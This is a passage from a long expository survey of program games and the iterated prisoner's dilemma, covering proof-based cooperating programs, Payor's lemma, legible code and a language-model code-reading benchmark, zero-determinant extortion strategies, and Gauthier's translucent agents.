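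A simulating program that runs out of time faces a similar choice, but it can't safely use the higher limit on g. A randomising opponent could cooperate quickly most of the time and occasionally run slowly before defecting. The simulator would then respond to each slow run separately, so the lower limit of 1/3 applies again.

Even where generosity helps, a larger search limit is better if there is enough computing time. Two DupocBots that find their proofs earn 3 points each, and DefectBot still earns only 1 against them. Another option is a program that needs a shorter proof, such as a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent will too." When the program plays a copy of itself, both halves of that statement describe the same action, so the proof is easy.

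No published experiment seems to compare these options. Duclaux and colleagues studied only deterministic programs, so none cooperates with an intermediate probability after a failed search.

### Confidence instead of proof

A program might be unable to prove that its opponent will cooperate but still assign a high probability to it. Filan sees the proof-based work as a model of agents with good beliefs about each other, and hopes that something like Löb's theorem still holds when those beliefs fall short of proof.

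Löb's theorem itself doesn't carry over to probabilistic beliefs, because its proof repeatedly infers B from A and "if A, then B". A program that is just over 90% confident in each of those premises can be sure only that B is more than 80% likely, and this lower bound falls further with each such step.

A related result, Payor's lemma, may avoid this problem. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem* uses it to prove group cooperation in about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for a proof that starts by establishing Löb's theorem. Let E be the statement that everyone cooperates, and let R be "if E is provable, then E is true." Each program cooperates if it can prove R. The system can therefore prove that if R is provable, E is true. The rest of the argument is short:

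1. If E is true, R is true as well, because its conclusion is true.
2. So if E is provable, R is provable.
3. If R is provable, every program cooperates, so E is true.
4. Combining steps 2 and 3, if E is provable, it is true. That statement is R, so the system has now proved R.
5. Each program can find this proof of R, so they all cooperate.

*Probabilistic Payor Lemma*, a forum post by Abram Demski, replaces "provable" with "more likely than some threshold." Step 2 then requires only that if B provably follows from A, B is at least as likely as A, so no confidence is lost along the way. Demski didn't establish that his full set of probability rules was consistent. This is difficult because a system that can describe its own probabilities can also form sentences such as "this sentence has a probability below one half."

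*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* argues that a logic Paul Christiano proposed in 2012 supplies a consistent basis. It also lets each member of a group have its own threshold, and the group cooperates when the evidence meets the highest one. A commenter objected that the argument relies on a false assumption connecting probability with provability. In Christiano's logic, a sentence stating that its own probability is below 1 must have probability 1, even though it is neither true nor provable. The post's author later called its framing somewhat confused.

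Another comment covers agents that cooperate only some of the time even when their condition for cooperating is met. If three such agents each cooperate with a probability above 2/3, their chances of defecting add up to less than 1, so there is some chance that all three cooperate. If each cooperates with 95% probability, that chance is at least 85%. This argument shows only that the agents would assign a high enough probability to cooperation, so whether they actually cooperate depends on how accurate their estimates are.

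*Comparing Payor and Loeb* explains why a probabilistic version of Payor's lemma would be useful. Whether two programs use Peano arithmetic or a slightly stronger system can determine whether a proof-based agreement works, even if both programs assign high probability to both systems being reliable. But the post does not find a general decision procedure based on the probabilistic lemma. In May 2026, the reference entry *Payor's Lemma* still said the lemma would provide cooperation under uncertainty "if it works out." Nobody appears to have published a working program that plays the prisoner's dilemma this way.

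## Clear behaviour and checkable code

In his 1984 book, *The Evolution of Co-operation*, Axelrod argued that tit for tat drew long-term cooperation from other players because they could understand it. In a one-shot program game, the opponent has no earlier moves to learn from but can read the rule itself as code. Whether reading it helps depends on how hard the code is to analyse.

### Learning a rule from moves

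Suppose a player knows only that its partner follows a fixed rule based on the player's last move. The partner could always cooperate, always defect, copy that move or do the opposite. The player can tell these four rules apart by cooperating once, defecting once and watching the replies. If the partner copies, the test lowers the player's score by about one point. The player then knows that steady cooperation earns 3 points a round and steady defection earns 1.

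*The evolution of cooperation* (2022), a reader's notes on Axelrod's book, quotes his warning about rules that other players can't work out. Some tournament entries were so complex that other programs could not distinguish them from random choice. A player that seems random also seems unresponsive, which gives its partner no reason to cooperate. Against a player that tosses a coin, always defecting earns an average of 3 points a round, compared with 1.5 for always cooperating. A complex rule may respond to every move, but this won't encourage cooperation if the partner can't detect the response.

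### Short code, easy proofs and cheap runs

Code can be short, easy to prove things about, and able to run with little compute. CooperateBot has all three properties, but many programs do not.

A program's behaviour can be hard to predict even when its code is short. A program that cooperates if the 10³⁰th decimal digit of pi is even fits on one line, but nobody knows a feasible way to find that digit. DupocBot is only a few lines long, yet most of the computer scientists Critch and colleagues asked wrongly predicted what it does against a copy of itself.

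A long program can be much easier to predict. Suppose a program's first instruction is to cooperate immediately if the opponent's text is DupocBot's, and the next million lines deal with everyone else. DupocBot can prove from the first instruction alone that this program will cooperate with it.

A neural network with a billion weights performs roughly a billion multiplications for each word or word fragment it reads, which takes a modern chip a fraction of a second. In principle, a record of the run is a proof of what the network outputs. Duclaux and colleagues describe simulation and proof as two sides of the same coin. But the record would contain billions of steps, far too many for a proof search limited to a billion characters. A shorter proof would have to use some pattern in the weights that explains the output, and it may be that nobody knows of one. Running the network avoids the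 search for a proof, but a run covers only one input, while a proof can cover all of them.

| Program | Short? | Easy to prove what it does? | Cheap to run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Program that depends on a distant digit of pi | Yes | No | No |
| Million-line program with a clear opening, against DupocBot | No | Yes | Yes |
| Large neural network | No | No | Yes |
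| DupocBot against its copy, trying proofs in alphabetical order | Yes | Yes, for someone who knows the argument | No |

The result in the last row depends on how DupocBot searches for proofs. Critch and colleagues point out that if both copies tried the right proof first, they would finish in a tiny fraction of a second and cooperate. Programmers could therefore save a great deal of computation by agreeing on which proofs to try first. But the right proof depends on the details of both programs, so faster checking would leave programmers less freedom to write their code differently.

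DupocBot rewards only cooperation that it can verify within its search limit. Critch and colleagues call this legible cooperation. DupocBot defects against a program whose code is too tangled for it to analyse, even if that program would have cooperated. This gives programmers a reason to write code that others can check. Critch and colleagues left open the question of when a population containing DupocBots would evolve until every program rewarded legible cooperation.

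### Visible code and understood code

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless this is true of all programs or of none.

Cooper and colleagues designed programs that punish opponents for using private random numbers. These programs can't determine in general whether an opponent's move depends on those numbers, so they check whether the opponent reads them. As a result, they treat an opponent that reads a private random number and ignores it the same as one that uses it.

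Many individual programs are still easy enough to understand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models can understand individual strategies. Their benchmark, SPARC, contains 239 strategies from the Axelrod-Python library. A model reads a strategy's code and predicts whether the strategy will cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. They found the correct answers by running the strategies.

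They also tested two altered versions of the code, with the logic unchanged, in case the models relied on comments or familiar names such as "tit for tat". In the masked version, they removed the comments and replaced the strategies' names with uninformative labels. In the obfuscated version, they replaced all the names, including those of variables and functions, with meaningless strings.

| Model | Plain code | Masked | Obfuscated |
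|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, with step-by-step prompting | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, with step-by-step prompting | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), with step-by-step prompting | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The best models lost only a few percentage points of accuracy when the variables were renamed, so they seem to have been following the code's logic. But renaming variables is a mild form of obfuscation, and a programmer who wanted to hide what a program does could also rearrange its logic. Prompting a model to reason step by step made a larger difference than renaming did, raising Mistral Small's accuracy on plain code from 40.2% to 79.7%.

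The models were significantly less accurate on strategies that make random choices. This may be partly because the benchmark's correct answers for these strategies depend to some extent on luck. For example, a strategy that defects at random in 10% of rounds has a 35% chance of getting through ten rounds without defecting.

Even o4-mini was wrong about one plain program in eight. Suppose two programs would cooperate if they read each other correctly. If each relied on a reader with this error rate, and the errors were independent, both would cooperate in only about 77% of games. Program games are also harder than SPARC, where strategies respond only to moves, so a model never has to predict a program that predicts it.

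All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones would probably do better, but nobody appears to have published their SPARC scores. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but to interpret strategies written in English. In this game, one player reads the other's strategy, then either splits a sum of money equally or keeps it all.

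Glass calls a strategy legible if its readers classify it correctly, based on its behaviour. When the sum is 60 and each extra unit is worth less than the last, receiving one share makes up for giving about five. A strategy therefore loses about five times as much when a reader wrongly refuses to share with it as when it wrongly shares with someone else. This makes being legible more important in this game than reading others accurately.

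A language model that misreads a strategy can cooperate with a defector or defect against a cooperator, whereas DupocBot never cooperates with a defector if its proof search is reliable.

One way to avoid mistaken cooperation is to have a language model look for a proof and a separate program check it. Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in the proof assistant Lean partly so that automated tools, including language models, could search for new proofs. The model might still miss a proof, but Lean would reject an invalid one.

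### What extra checks cost

Glynatsi and colleagues found that clever strategies can win repeated-game tournaments, where most opponents follow fixed rules and a strategy loses little by being hard to understand. A program can lose much more by being hard to understand when its opponent cooperates only after proving something about it.

Suppose DupocBot can find proofs of up to 10,000 characters, and the shortest proof that its opponent will cooperate is 7,000 characters long. If each extra check in the opponent's code adds 1,000 characters to the proof, DupocBot still cooperates after three extra checks but defects after four, even if the checks never change the opponent's move.

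Other checks can prevent cooperation no matter how long an agent searches for a proof. For example, PrudentBot's check for unconditional cooperators can stop it from cooperating with another PrudentBot that uses different proof systems.

Barasz and colleagues describe a more extreme example called WaitFairBot. In its simplest form, it cooperates if Peano arithmetic is consistent and proves that its opponent will cooperate. The paper treats programs as logical formulas, so a program can include a condition that no computation could fully check. The consistency condition is almost certainly true, but Peano arithmetic can't prove it. An ordinary FairBot therefore can't prove that WaitFairBot will cooperate, and both defect. WaitFairBot even defects against its own copy, because a proof that the copy cooperates would also prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

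A FairBot that searches for proofs in the stronger system PA+1 can cooperate with this version, but harder versions of WaitFairBot have an extra condition that only a still stronger system can prove. Barasz and colleagues state, without giving the full proof, that if one of their proof-based programs defects against DefectBot, it will not cooperate with any sufficiently hard version.

FairBots can still cooperate when one searches for proofs in a stronger system than the other. The difficulty arises when a program's cooperation depends on something its partner can't prove.

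### Judging behaviour instead of text

A more robust program than CliqueBot would respond to what its opponent does and disregard how the code looks.

Barasz and colleagues call two programs behaviourally equivalent if Peano arithmetic proves that they make the same move against every opponent. They call a program behavioural if it provably makes the same move against any two equivalent opponents. FairBot and PrudentBot are behavioural, but CliqueBot is not.

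Glass claims that in program games, rewriting a program without changing its behaviour prevents others from recognising it as cooperative. This is true of CliqueBot, but the theorem of Barasz and colleagues shows that it isn't true of FairBot, at least when proofs can be any length. If the proof search has a length limit, a rewrite can still prevent cooperation by making the shortest proof too long.

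Judging programs only by their behaviour also ignores some differences that can affect payoffs. JustBot and FairBot both cooperate only after proving that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, so they make the same move against every opponent. But an opponent that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text will defect against JustBot. JustBot still cooperates, so the opponent earns 5 points, whereas FairBot and this opponent cooperate with each other. A program that judges only behaviour could not exploit JustBot in this way, because it would have to exploit FairBot too, and FairBot cannot be exploited.

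Glass uses a stricter definition, under which two strategies are equivalent only if every other strategy in the pool also treats them the same way. JustBot and FairBot therefore stop being equivalent once the program that looks for FairBot's text joins the pool.

Behavioural programs can also reward undesirable behaviour. TrollBot, another example from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program cooperates with DefectBot. The researchers point out that no program can do best against every opponent, because someone could always write an opponent that punishes it for some feature of its code.

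Researchers have not settled on a formal definition of this kind of robustness. Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist at his conference poster found the lack of one strange. Filan suggested calling a program impartial if it treats two opponents alike whenever they behave the same way towards impartial programs. The definition is circular, but he thought it might work if it started from one simple program assumed to be impartial.

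### The code that actually runs

Barasz and colleagues single out the perfectly reliable exchange of source code as the most notably artificial part of their setup.

Duclaux and colleagues consider the case where each programmer can always switch to a program that makes a different move but looks the same to the opponent. They prove that, when programmers don't randomise over which program to submit, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game in which players choose their moves without randomising. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players therefore defect, however easy it is to prove that the code they show would cooperate.

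Testing the running program doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Duclaux and colleagues note that a program can behave well on every test and differently in the real game if it can distinguish the two.

Even so, detection doesn't have to be certain to deter cheating. Suppose a programmer shows CliqueBot but runs DefectBot against a real CliqueBot, and an inspector catches the switch with probability d before the programs move. If the inspector catches it, CliqueBot defects and the cheating programmer gets 1 point; otherwise the programmer gets 5. The average is 5 − 4d, which is no better than the 3 points for mutual cooperation if d is at least 1/2. The continuation probability must also be at least 1/2 for grim trigger to deter defection.

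## Extortion in repeated play and between programs

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that many simple strategies can force a partner to accept an unfair share. For three decades after Axelrod's tournaments, game theorists had generally assumed that none could. Tit for tat won those tournaments without ever outscoring a partner, and Axelrod advised other players not to be envious.

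### A rule that fixes a ratio

Press and Dyson studied strategies that depend only on the last round. Each consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. For certain choices of these probabilities, the two players' average payoffs over a long game satisfy a fixed linear equation, whatever the other player does. They called these zero-determinant strategies because they make the determinant of a certain matrix zero.

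An extortion strategy uses the equation to claim an unequal share. One of Press and Dyson's examples forces the extortioner's gain over mutual defection to be three times the other player's gain. The table shows how to derive that strategy's four probabilities when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the extortioner's move first in each pair.

| Last round | Extortioner's gain over 1 | Other player's gain over 1 | Extortioner's gain minus 3 × the other's | Divided by 26 | Chance of cooperating next |
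|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To get the last column, start from 1 if the extortioner has just cooperated and from 0 if it has just defected, then add the number in the column before. (Dividing by any number from 13 upwards would enforce the same ratio.)

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, explain without determinants why this works. Over a long game, the changes in the extortioner's chance of cooperating must average zero, because a probability can't keep rising or falling forever. Each change equals the extortioner's gain minus three times the other player's gain, all divided by 26, so that difference must also average zero. The argument assumes nothing about how the other player chooses its moves,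 so the other player can't escape this relation by using a longer memory or a cleverer rule.

The average payoffs against three simple opponents are as follows.

| Opponent | Extortioner's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 41/11 ≈ 3.73 | 21/11 ≈ 1.91 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |

The extortioner cooperates with the full cooperator in 7 rounds out of 11, just often enough to make cooperating worthwhile. A greedier extortioner, with a factor of 10, gets 4.13 and leaves the full cooperator 1.31. As the factor grows, the extortioner's payoff approaches 4.33 and the other player's falls towards 1, which it could get by defecting.

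Tit for tat belongs to the same family. Its factor is 1, so it forces the two players' average payoffs to be equal in a long game.

Other zero-determinant strategies, called equalizers, fix the other player's payoff. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player who cooperates with probabilities 0.99, 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 after CC, CD, DC and DD holds any opponent to an average of exactly 2. No player can fix its own payoff in this way. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies that Dominate any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge, Press recalled that he came across these strategies because a program he had written kept crashing. The program worked only if a player's strategy affected that player's own score, which it does not against an equalizer.

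Press also suggested that two players who understand equalizers could each agree to set the other's score at 3 and to lower it for a while if the other broke the agreement. Neither could gain by cheating, since neither controls its own score.

### Why a learner gives in

Against an extortioner with a factor of 3, any increase in a player's average payoff raises the extortioner's by three times as much. Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner with a factor of 5 that never changed its strategy, playing against an opponent that kept adopting small changes that increased its own payoff. In all ten runs they plotted, the extortioner ended up with its maximum of 3.94 and the opponent with 1.59.

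*Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2022) proves that every such series of improvements ends with the opponent cooperating steadily, even when later rounds count for less. The proof requires T + S to exceed 2P, as it does with Axelrod's payoffs, and δ to be high enough for these strategies to exist. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (Ichinose and Masuda, 2018) finds that with those payoffs, equalizers need a δ of at least 1/2, the same minimum that grim trigger needs to deter defection. By the equations in the 2022 paper, an extortioner can enforce a factor of 3 only if δ is at least 9/13, or about 0.69, and it must defect in the first round.

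Press and Dyson compare extortion to the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. A player who realises that the extortioner might change strategy can refuse to cooperate and hope for better terms. But refusing is useless if the extortioner has fixed the strategy and, in Press and Dyson's words, "gone to lunch".

### Extortioners in tournaments and populations

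Stewart and Plotkin (2012), in *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, responded to the discovery with a tournament of 19 strategies. Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments* lists the results, but notes that some details of the strategies are unclear in the original article. EXTORT-2, an extortion strategy with a factor of 2, came second by matches won but 18th by points. ZDGTFT-2, also a zero-determinant strategy but a generous one, came first by points but 16th by matches won. Generous tit for tat and tit for two tats came second and third by points, but at or near the bottom by matches won.

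Extortion scores poorly partly because extortioners do badly against each other. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything*, point out that these strategies never cooperate after mutual defection. Two extortioners therefore end up defecting every round and average 1 point a round. If extortion spreads through a population, extortioners meet each other more often and lose their advantage.

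Adami and Hintze also describe a strategy that wins every match but still dies out. The equalizer that holds opponents to 2 points averages about 2.45 against win-stay, lose-shift. But two win-stay, lose-shift players earn 3 each, while two equalizers earn only 2 each. In the population model, win-stay, lose-shift drove the equalizer to extinction from every starting mix they tried.

Equalizers would do better if they could recognise one another. Adami and Hintze gave them a tag, so that they could cooperate among themselves and control everyone else. The tagged equalizers could displace unconditional defectors if they started as more than 20% of the population. But they needed more than 69% against defectors that also recognised and cooperated with their own kind, and rivals could copy the tag.

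Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that extortion did well only in very small populations, of up to about ten players with their settings, where outscoring the other players matters more than earning a lot. In larger populations, it mainly helped the population move from defection to cooperation. A population of unconditional defectors can remain stuck for a long time because the first few cooperative players do badly. Extortioners do no worse than the defectors in such a population, so they can spread by chance, and win-stay, lose-shift can then replace them.

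The outcome changed when extortioners and their victims belonged to separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes living inside them, so that extortioners never met each other. If the microbes evolved faster, the hosts came to use extortion and took more than 90% of the gains from cooperation on average. The slower population benefits because it sticks to its demands while the other adapts to them.

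### Generous strategies and unbending opponents

A generous zero-determinant strategy uses the payoff for mutual cooperation as its baseline, instead of the payoff for mutual defection. ZDGTFT-2 cooperates with probabilities 1, 1/8, 1 and 1/4 after CC, CD, DC and DD. This forces its average score to fall short of the 3 points for mutual cooperation by twice as much as the other player's does. If the other player always defects, ZDGTFT-2 averages 0.78 and the defector 1.89, so their shortfalls are 2.22 and 1.11. If the other player always cooperates, both earn 3.

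Like extortion, a generous strategy gives the other player a reason to cooperate, but it never leaves the generous player ahead. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013), populations that started with extortion and could use only zero-determinant strategies evolved towards generosity. When any strategy with a one-round memory could appear, all but the smallest populations spent over 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as expected by chance.

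In a large population with weak selection, a generous player's shortfall can be at most about twice its opponent's if its strategy is to remain robust. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a strategy that always answers cooperation with cooperation can therefore forgive at most 2/7 of defections, or about 29%. Generous tit for tat can forgive up to 2/3 against a single opponent. The limit is much stricter in a population because a player who forgives more than 2/7 of defections can help an invader earn more than the rest of the population.

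Generous strategies also make extortion unprofitable. When an extortioner with factor χ plays ZDGTFT-2, each strategy enforces its own equation, and the two equations determine both payoffs. With Axelrod's payoffs, the extortioner gets (4χ − 1)/(2χ − 1).

| Extortion factor | Extortioner's payoff | ZDGTFT-2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.83 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 2.05 | 1.11 |

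Against some opponents, an extortioner earns less the more it demands, and would do best to reduce its extortion factor towards 1, where both players get 3. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, call these opponents unbending and identify several classes of them. An unbending player keeps its strategy fixed and leaves the extortioner to adapt, which reverses the roles in Press and Dyson's simulation.

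Chen and Fu also list win-stay, lose-shift as unbending, but whether it is depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an extortioner facing it averages 2.36 with an extortion factor of 3 and 2.56 with a factor of 10, so the extortioner still gains by demanding more. Demanding more instead lowers the extortioner's score if T + S is less than 2P, meaning that a lone defector and a lone cooperator together get less than two defectors. Win-stay, lose-shift can then even score higher than the extortioner.

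### People against extortioners

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program that used one of two extortion strategies or one of two generous ones. The researchers did not tell the students that they were playing a computer.

Every strategy made full cooperation the most profitable response, but the students cooperated in only 34.2% of rounds with extortioners, compared with 67.7% with generous programs. The extortioners earned more than their human partners on average, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortioners. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortioners never cooperated, compared with only one of the 30 facing generous programs.

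Refusing cost the students money. Against the stronger extortioner, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the extortioner about 2.9 cents. More than half of the students said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. Some may not have had time to work out the best response, but the generous programs were just as complicated and got much more cooperation.

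Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether playing longer or knowing that the opponent was a computer would change the result. They had 256 students play either 60 or 500 rounds against the stronger extortioner or the stronger generous program from the earlier experiment, and told half of them that they were playing a computer. Extortion scored higher than generosity only when the students knew this and played 500 rounds, averaging 2.94 points a round compared with 2.26. In those games, cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred. Over the last 60 rounds the extortioner averaged 3.13, more than a player gets from mutual cooperation.

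These students were in much the position Press and Dyson had described, facing an opponent that would not change its strategy. Wang and colleagues suggest that people care less about fairness from a machine. Punishing a machine in the hope that it will relent also makes less sense, although the experiment couldn't separate these two explanations.

### An extortion program for a single game

Extortion might seem to suit program games, because every opponent is a fixed piece of code. Nobody appears to have published a one-shot extortion program, but one is easy to construct for the donation game.

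Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund give a formula for extortion strategies that look only at the other player's last move. These strategies always defect after a defection. After cooperation, they cooperate with probability

(b + χc)/(c + χb).

With b = 3, c = 1 and an extortion factor of 5, this is 8/16, or one half. The program version simulates its opponent instead of looking at an earlier move:

```
extortion program(opponent):
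    with probability ε:
        return Defect
    otherwise:
        if opponent(extortion program) returns Cooperate:
            return Cooperate with probability 1/2, else Defect
        return Defect
```

Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability x, and ε is small enough to ignore. The extortion program then cooperates with probability x/2. It earns 3x − x/2 = 2.5x on average, and the opponent earns 3x/2 − x = 0.5x, so the extortion program gains five times as much as the opponent. If the opponent cooperates fully, it earns 0.5 and the extortion program earns 2.5. (If ε is 0.01, the figures are 0.485 and 2.505.) An opponent that defects earns nothing, so full cooperation is its best response.

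Two extortion programs defect against each other, just as two extortioners do in repeated play, so neither gets anything from the other. Their chain of simulations can end only in a defection, and every copy responds to a defection by defecting.

The ε-grounded FairBot holds the extortion program to almost nothing as well. Let f be FairBot's probability of cooperating and e the extortion program's. With FairBot's ε at 0.01 and the other program's still negligible,

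f = 0.01 + 0.99e and e = f/2,

which gives f ≈ 0.020 and e ≈ 0.010. FairBot cooperates about 2% of the time, and the extortion program about half as often. Each copy of the extortion program halves the chance of cooperation, and FairBot passes on whatever is left, so a long chain destroys nearly all of it.

Even modest demands have a large effect. The table varies how often the extortion program cooperates after seeing cooperation.

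| Chance of answering cooperation with cooperation | Extortion factor | Payoff against CooperateBot | FairBot's cooperation | Payoff against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.24 | 2.1 | 9.2% | 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 1.8 | 2.25 | 3.9% | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.0% | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 13 | 2.6 | 1.7% | 0.04 |

A programmer who expected to meet FairBot would do far better to submit another FairBot and earn 2 points. FairBot is unbending in Chen and Fu's terms, because the more an extortioner demands, the less it earns against FairBot. The ε-grounded FairBot is a mildly generous zero-determinant strategy in the donation game. When its opponent scores below 2 points, FairBot's shortfall is (2 + ε)/(2 − 3ε) times its opponent's, or about 2% larger when ε is 0.01.

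A larger ε makes FairBot easier to extort. If ε is 1/3, the extortion program with a factor of 5 earns 1.25 against it. If ε is 2/3, the highest value that deters defection in this game, the extortion program earns 2, the same as it would by cooperating fairly.

CliqueBot and the proof-based FairBot refuse extortion completely. CliqueBot defects because the extortion program's text differs from its own. The proof-based FairBot defects because it can't prove that the extortion program will cooperate, because it often doesn't. The extortion program defects against both, so both players in each game get 0.

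### Extortion that needs a history

One simulation per copy is enough for this program because payoffs in the donation game are a simple sum, with cooperation reducing a player's own payoff by the same amount whatever the other player does. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Press and Dyson's formulas imply that any strategy with an extortion factor above 1 must also depend on its own last move. Their example cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, but only 7/26 after defecting against a cooperator.

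A programmer who wanted to enforce a factor of 3 with Axelrod's payoffs would therefore need one of the programs that simulate a whole imagined history. In the corresponding repeated game, δ is 1 − ε and must be at least 9/13, so ε can be at most 4/13, or about 0.31.

Programs can also reach unequal outcomes without an extortion strategy. The folk theorems for repeated games and for program games, including Tennenholtz's, allow such outcomes. Roemheld (2013), in *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief*, stresses that the theorem for repeated games shows only which payoffs players could reach in equilibrium, not which they will reach. In the donation game, one player could earn nearly 2.67 while the other earns barely more than 0.

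But an unequal outcome is an equilibrium only if neither programmer can gain by submitting a different program. CooperateBot is the best response to the extortion program, but the two are not in equilibrium, because the extortioner's programmer could earn 3 instead of 2.5 by submitting DefectBot. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund noticed a similar incentive in repeated play, where extortioners that have induced their partners to cooperate would gain by always defecting.

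The division of 2.5 and 0.5 is stable only if the victim's program leaves the extortioner's programmer nothing to gain by switching to another program. For example, it could cooperate only with programs whose text exactly matches the extortion program. The victim's programmer would then be helping to enforce an unfair agreement, and could just as easily have written a program that enforced 2 points each.

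### A demand that the other programmer can anticipate

In repeated play, a victim may not notice extortion for some time. No single move reveals it, because an extortioner looks like an ordinary conditional cooperator with a slight bias in its own favour. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2019) describes a way to measure extortion from past moves, by recording how often a player cooperates after each of the four outcomes and calculating how far those rates are from the nearest extortion strategy. In a program game, the demand is in the code, so an opponent doesn't need a record of past moves but still has to understand the code.

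Reading the demand doesn't by itself make it easier to resist. A program that chooses the best response to whatever code it reads would immediately cooperate with the extortion program and accept 0.5, whereas Press and Dyson's learner gave in over many small steps. A programmer who sees the extortion program before submitting anything would also give in, if the extortioner can no longer change that program.

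When both programmers submit at the same time, each must decide what to do about extortion before knowing whether the other will attempt it, which makes refusal more useful. Suppose every opponent would cooperate with a fair program, so a fair program earns 2, but only a fraction r would give in to extortion with a factor of 5, while the rest would defect. Extortion earns 2.5r on average, so it does better than fairness only if r is above 80%. Even the most extreme version, which leaves its victims almost nothing, does better only if more than 75% of opponents give in.

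A program that defects against an extortion program does give up the 0.5 it could have had. If nobody anticipates such refusals or changes their programs in response, refusing achieves nothing, just as it did against Press and Dyson's absent extortioner.

Partial refusal gives up less of the payoff. A program that recognised this extortion program could cooperate with it 79% of the time. The extortion program would then average 1.975, slightly less than the 2 it could have earned by being fair, and the refusing program would still get 0.395. Oesterheld suggested the same approach for opponents that insist on an unequal split. A program using it must work out exactly how much its opponent is demanding, which could be difficult if the opponent's code is complicated. The ε-grounded FairBot discourages extortion without analysing the code, but it gives up nearly all of the 0.5.

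An extortion program could also avoid the losses from meeting its own copies by first comparing texts, cooperating if they match, and extorting everyone else. Adami and Hintze's players needed a tag for this, but a program can read its opponent's code directly. Two copies would earn 2 each and be in equilibrium, since a programmer who switched to any other program would get at most 0.5. But if the copies differed by a single space, each would try to extort the other and both would defect.

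Extortion is close to what Axelrod meant by envy, because it guarantees a lead over the other player but not a good score. In the donation game, the extortion program earns five times as much as FairBot, but it earns only 0.05 points while FairBot earns 0.01, when each could have earned 2.

*Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes experiments that gave people a bonus for being ahead. Chen and Fu report that some of the extortioners' partners eventually stopped punishing them, though occasional defections still reduced the extortioners' earnings. A programmer has a similar reason to ignore Axelrod's advice if the contest counts matches won instead of points.

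## Agents that can be only partly inspected

In a program game, each program can read all of the other's code. People who deal with each other usually know something about each other, but much less than that. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier called such agents translucent, meaning that others can read their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that firms and countries may be easier to read than individuals, because they may have to deliberate in public before they act.

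### Recognising a cooperator

Gauthier compared two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always makes the move that is best for itself, so it defects in a single prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates with agents it believes are also constrained maximisers, and defects against the rest. *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) quotes Gauthier's remark that a constrained maximiser "does not play into their hands" when it meets straightforward maximisers. A constrained maximiser accepts any joint plan that gives it nearly what it would expect from fully rational cooperation.

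Whether this disposition pays depends on three numbers. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools one of them. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, every agent gets at least 1 unless someone exploits it. A constrained maximiser gains 2 more when it cooperates with its own kind and loses 1 when an opponent fools it, so it averages

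1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q.

A straightforward maximiser gains 4 whenever it fools someone, and averages 1 + 4rq. The constrained maximiser therefore does better if

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better than straightforward maximisers only when p is more than 2.5 times q. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, constrained maximisers average 1.7 points and straightforward maximisers 1.4. If q rises to 0.4, constrained maximisers average 1.6 and straightforward maximisers 1.8.

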